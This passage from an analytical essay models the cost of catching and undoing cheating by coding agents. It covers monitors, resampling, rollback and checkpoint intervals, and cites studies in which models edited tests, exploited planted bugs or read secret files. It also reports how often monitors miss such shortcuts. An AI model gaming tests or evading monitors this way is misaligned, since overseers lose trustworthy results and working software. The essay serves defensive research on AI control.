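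When an agent's shortcut goes unnoticed for longer, it has more time to cause others, so another result from the theory doesn't hold. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Aupy, Benoit and colleagues prove that a delay in noticing errors doesn't change the best checkpoint interval and only adds to the time lost per error, as a longer outage would. Contagion also makes $M = 600$ a cautious assumption, because regular rollbacks would stop some of the ten shortcuts from happening. If only 2.6 happened, the best interval would be 68 minutes and the overhead about 6% before false alarms, though checking that rarely would leave more time for contagion.

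If a monitor misses a shortcut, the harness may save a spoiled checkpoint, so it has to keep older ones. In one of the 2013 examples, a supercomputer keeps its last three checkpoints during a ten-day job. When saving became ten times faster, the best interval between checkpoints fell from about 100 minutes to less than 35, but the risk of having no clean checkpoint left and having to restart the job rose from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 2.

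Agents can avoid that problem by keeping every checkpoint, which takes little storage. Saving every 35 minutes for 100 hours produces about 170 checkpoints. Akewar and Ranjan's compressed checkpoints averaged 14 MB, and 170 of that size would take up about 2.4 GB. The files of a real invoicing service might take up much more, but probably not enough to justify deleting old checkpoints during the run.

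Aupy and colleagues suggest finding the last clean checkpoint by binary search, which starts at the middle checkpoint and keeps halving the remaining range. This takes about eight checks for 170 checkpoints. It works well for the altered invoice test, which a program can compare with the original, but less well with a language-model monitor, because one missed shortcut would make a spoiled checkpoint look clean. The best monitor that Li and colleagues tested missed 27% of cheating commands even when it could read the whole run.

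### What each intervention costs

Almost all of the two minutes assumed for a check is time for the monitor, because saving takes only seconds. Akewar and Ranjan's checkpoints took an average of 4.4 seconds to save and 9.7 seconds to restore, although they didn't include running programs. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a coding agent may also install packages, fill databases and start services, and that a record of source code changes preserves none of these. The invoicing migration needs all of them, but Dong and colleagues measured only about a second to save a whole virtual machine.

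The harness could save more often than it checks, but this would gain little. When a save took six seconds and a check took 100, the best pattern in the 2013 paper had one check for every three saves, and checking still accounted for most of the overhead.

The table below compares the interventions, with restarting split into its two forms.

| Intervention | Channel cleared | Added cost | Work lost | What remains |
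|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | All four, if the monitor flags the action | A check before every action and a few extra draws | One proposed action | Shortcuts that the monitor misses |
| Scrubbing | Context | Finding the passages, and one more expensive request | None | Altered files, notes and other agents' copies |
| Context reset | Context | Writing and reading a handoff | Details missing from the handoff | Altered files, notes and copies |
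| Subtask restart | Files, and context if a new agent does the work | Doing one subtask again | That subtask and anything built on it | Notes and copies |
| Rollback | Context, files and notes saved in the checkpoint | Seconds to restore, then repeated work | Everything since the checkpoint | Copies and effects outside the run |

Resampling discards the least work, but its checks can use the most compute because every action needs one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, asking the model whether a single step was right took 87.4% as many tokens as solving the step. At that rate, checking every action would nearly double the number of tokens used. A monitor that reads the model's internal states, like the one Jiang and colleagues built, uses no extra tokens.

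The main reason to use resampling is to prevent seeds. If it stops 80% of seeds and 80% of follow-ups, $S$ falls to 0.4, $n$ to 0.16 and the total number of shortcuts from 10 to 0.5. The figure for follow-ups is optimistic, because resampling works less well when the context already contains a shortcut. Having fewer shortcuts also reduces the overhead of periodic checks, but by at most about 9 percentage points (from 11.5% to 2.6%), which is too little to offset checks that nearly double the cost of the model.

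Periodic checks with rollback take 16.5 hours of agent time over the 100-hour run. With an 80% catch rate and $n = 0.8$, they reduce the shortcuts left in the finished work from 10 to about 0.5, which works out to 1.7 hours for each one removed. That is worthwhile if a developer would otherwise need an afternoon to find a wrong invoice total and correct everything built on it. At $n = 0.2$, there are fewer shortcuts to remove, and removing each one takes about five hours. This could still be worthwhile for invoices, but perhaps not for an internal prototype.

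### From cheap measures to costly ones

The easiest measures come before the run. Making the test files read-only takes almost no effort and blocks the step-40 edit. Telling the agent not to cheat also helps somewhat. In single games with five models, Roth and colleagues found that every model cheated less when the prompt told it to follow the rules, and even less when the prompt explicitly forbade cheating, though some cheating continued. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, so a harness should check more often during difficult work.

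At the first flag in a run, the harness should resample the action. This requires generating one more action, and in a clean context the flag is probably a false alarm.

Further flags justify a more drastic response. The monitor in the resampling calculation flags 3.6% of draws in a clean context and 49% in a contaminated one, so each flag multiplies the odds of contamination by about 14. If one context in 20 is contaminated initially, a single flag raises the probability to 42% and a second raises it to 91%. If five unflagged actions followed the first flag instead, the probability would fall to about 3%. Flags count as separate evidence only if they come from different steps, because false alarms tend to cluster at the same step.

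The number of flags the harness should wait for depends on how much work its response would discard. With $n = 0.8$, a shortcut leads to four more on average. If each takes two hours to find and repair, ignoring a contaminated context adds about eight hours of work. A rollback that loses half an hour is then worthwhile if the probability of contamination is above 6%, and one flag is enough to establish that. A rollback that loses four hours needs a probability above 50%, and therefore two flags. If a rollback would lose a full day, the harness should look for a repair that discards less work, even if the shortcut is certain.

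A second flag should also start a search for the seed, because the choice of repair depends on what the shortcut changed. The search can begin with quick tests, such as comparing the test files with the originals, before a slower monitor reads the run. *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar choice between error detectors that differ in running time and in the share of errors they find.

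If the harness discarded every suspicious proposal before running it, but the refusals are still in the context, scrubbing them is enough. If the shortcut changed files in the last half hour, a rollback is simple and loses little work. If the harness finds the damage much later, as when it discovers the step-40 edit at step 300, restarting the subtask in a new context will usually lose less work than a rollback.

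If flags return after a rollback to a clean checkpoint, contagion is no longer a good explanation. The model may consistently tend to cheat at that step, the monitor may be wrong to flag it, or the task may have no honest solution. Rolling back again would probably waste more work. A person should look at the failing test, or a different model should attempt the step.

### Which inputs researchers have measured

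The times for saving and restoring are the best known, and several studies report catch rates and false alarm rates. But the rates from Bercovich and colleagues are for whole runs, and a monitor might do better or worse on half an hour of work. There is no comparable figure for how long such a check takes, so most of the assumed two minutes is a guess.

The number of seeds depends heavily on the opportunities to cheat that an agent meets. Roth and colleagues had 12 models play three games with different ways to cheat. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer file, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs and edited them in 6%. A company would have to count seeds in its own projects to get a useful value of $S$.

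The closest evidence for $b$ is Vaid's experiment, where a fresh start with notes cut the effect of an earlier cheat from 38 percentage points to 7, a reduction of about 82%. This is close to the assumed 90%, but the fresh start came immediately after the first problem, and the experiment had no altered files that could carry the shortcut forward.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of $n$ for any current model. Vaid's result covers only the next problem, so it can't provide one. $n$ would be about 1.1 if the 38 points applied to each of three later temptations, or about 0.4 if the effect faded after one. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary work, because Vaid's agents could pass the faulty tests only by cheating.

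Counting shortcuts in existing runs doesn't give $n$ either. Zheng and colleagues found 419 episodes in the 314 runs that contained a shortcut, or 1.33 per run. If each run had one seed, the formula would give $n = 0.25$. But the annotators merged causally linked shortcuts, so the count leaves out the follow-on shortcuts that $n$ measures.

An experiment could estimate $n$ by copying a clean run partway through, inserting a shortcut into one copy, and counting the later shortcuts in both. If the altered copies contain $E$ extra shortcuts on average, not counting the inserted one, then

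$$E = \frac{n}{1-n}, \qquad n = \frac{E}{1+E}$$

It would need many pairs, because agents vary a great deal between attempts. When Zhuang and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and strategy three times, in about a quarter of cases the three runs didn't all have the same outcome. If $n$ were 0.8, a hundred pairs would give an estimate of about 4 for $E$, with a standard error of at least 1. An $E$ of 0.25 would mean that $n$ is only 0.2, and the company would do better to spend its money on preventing seeds.
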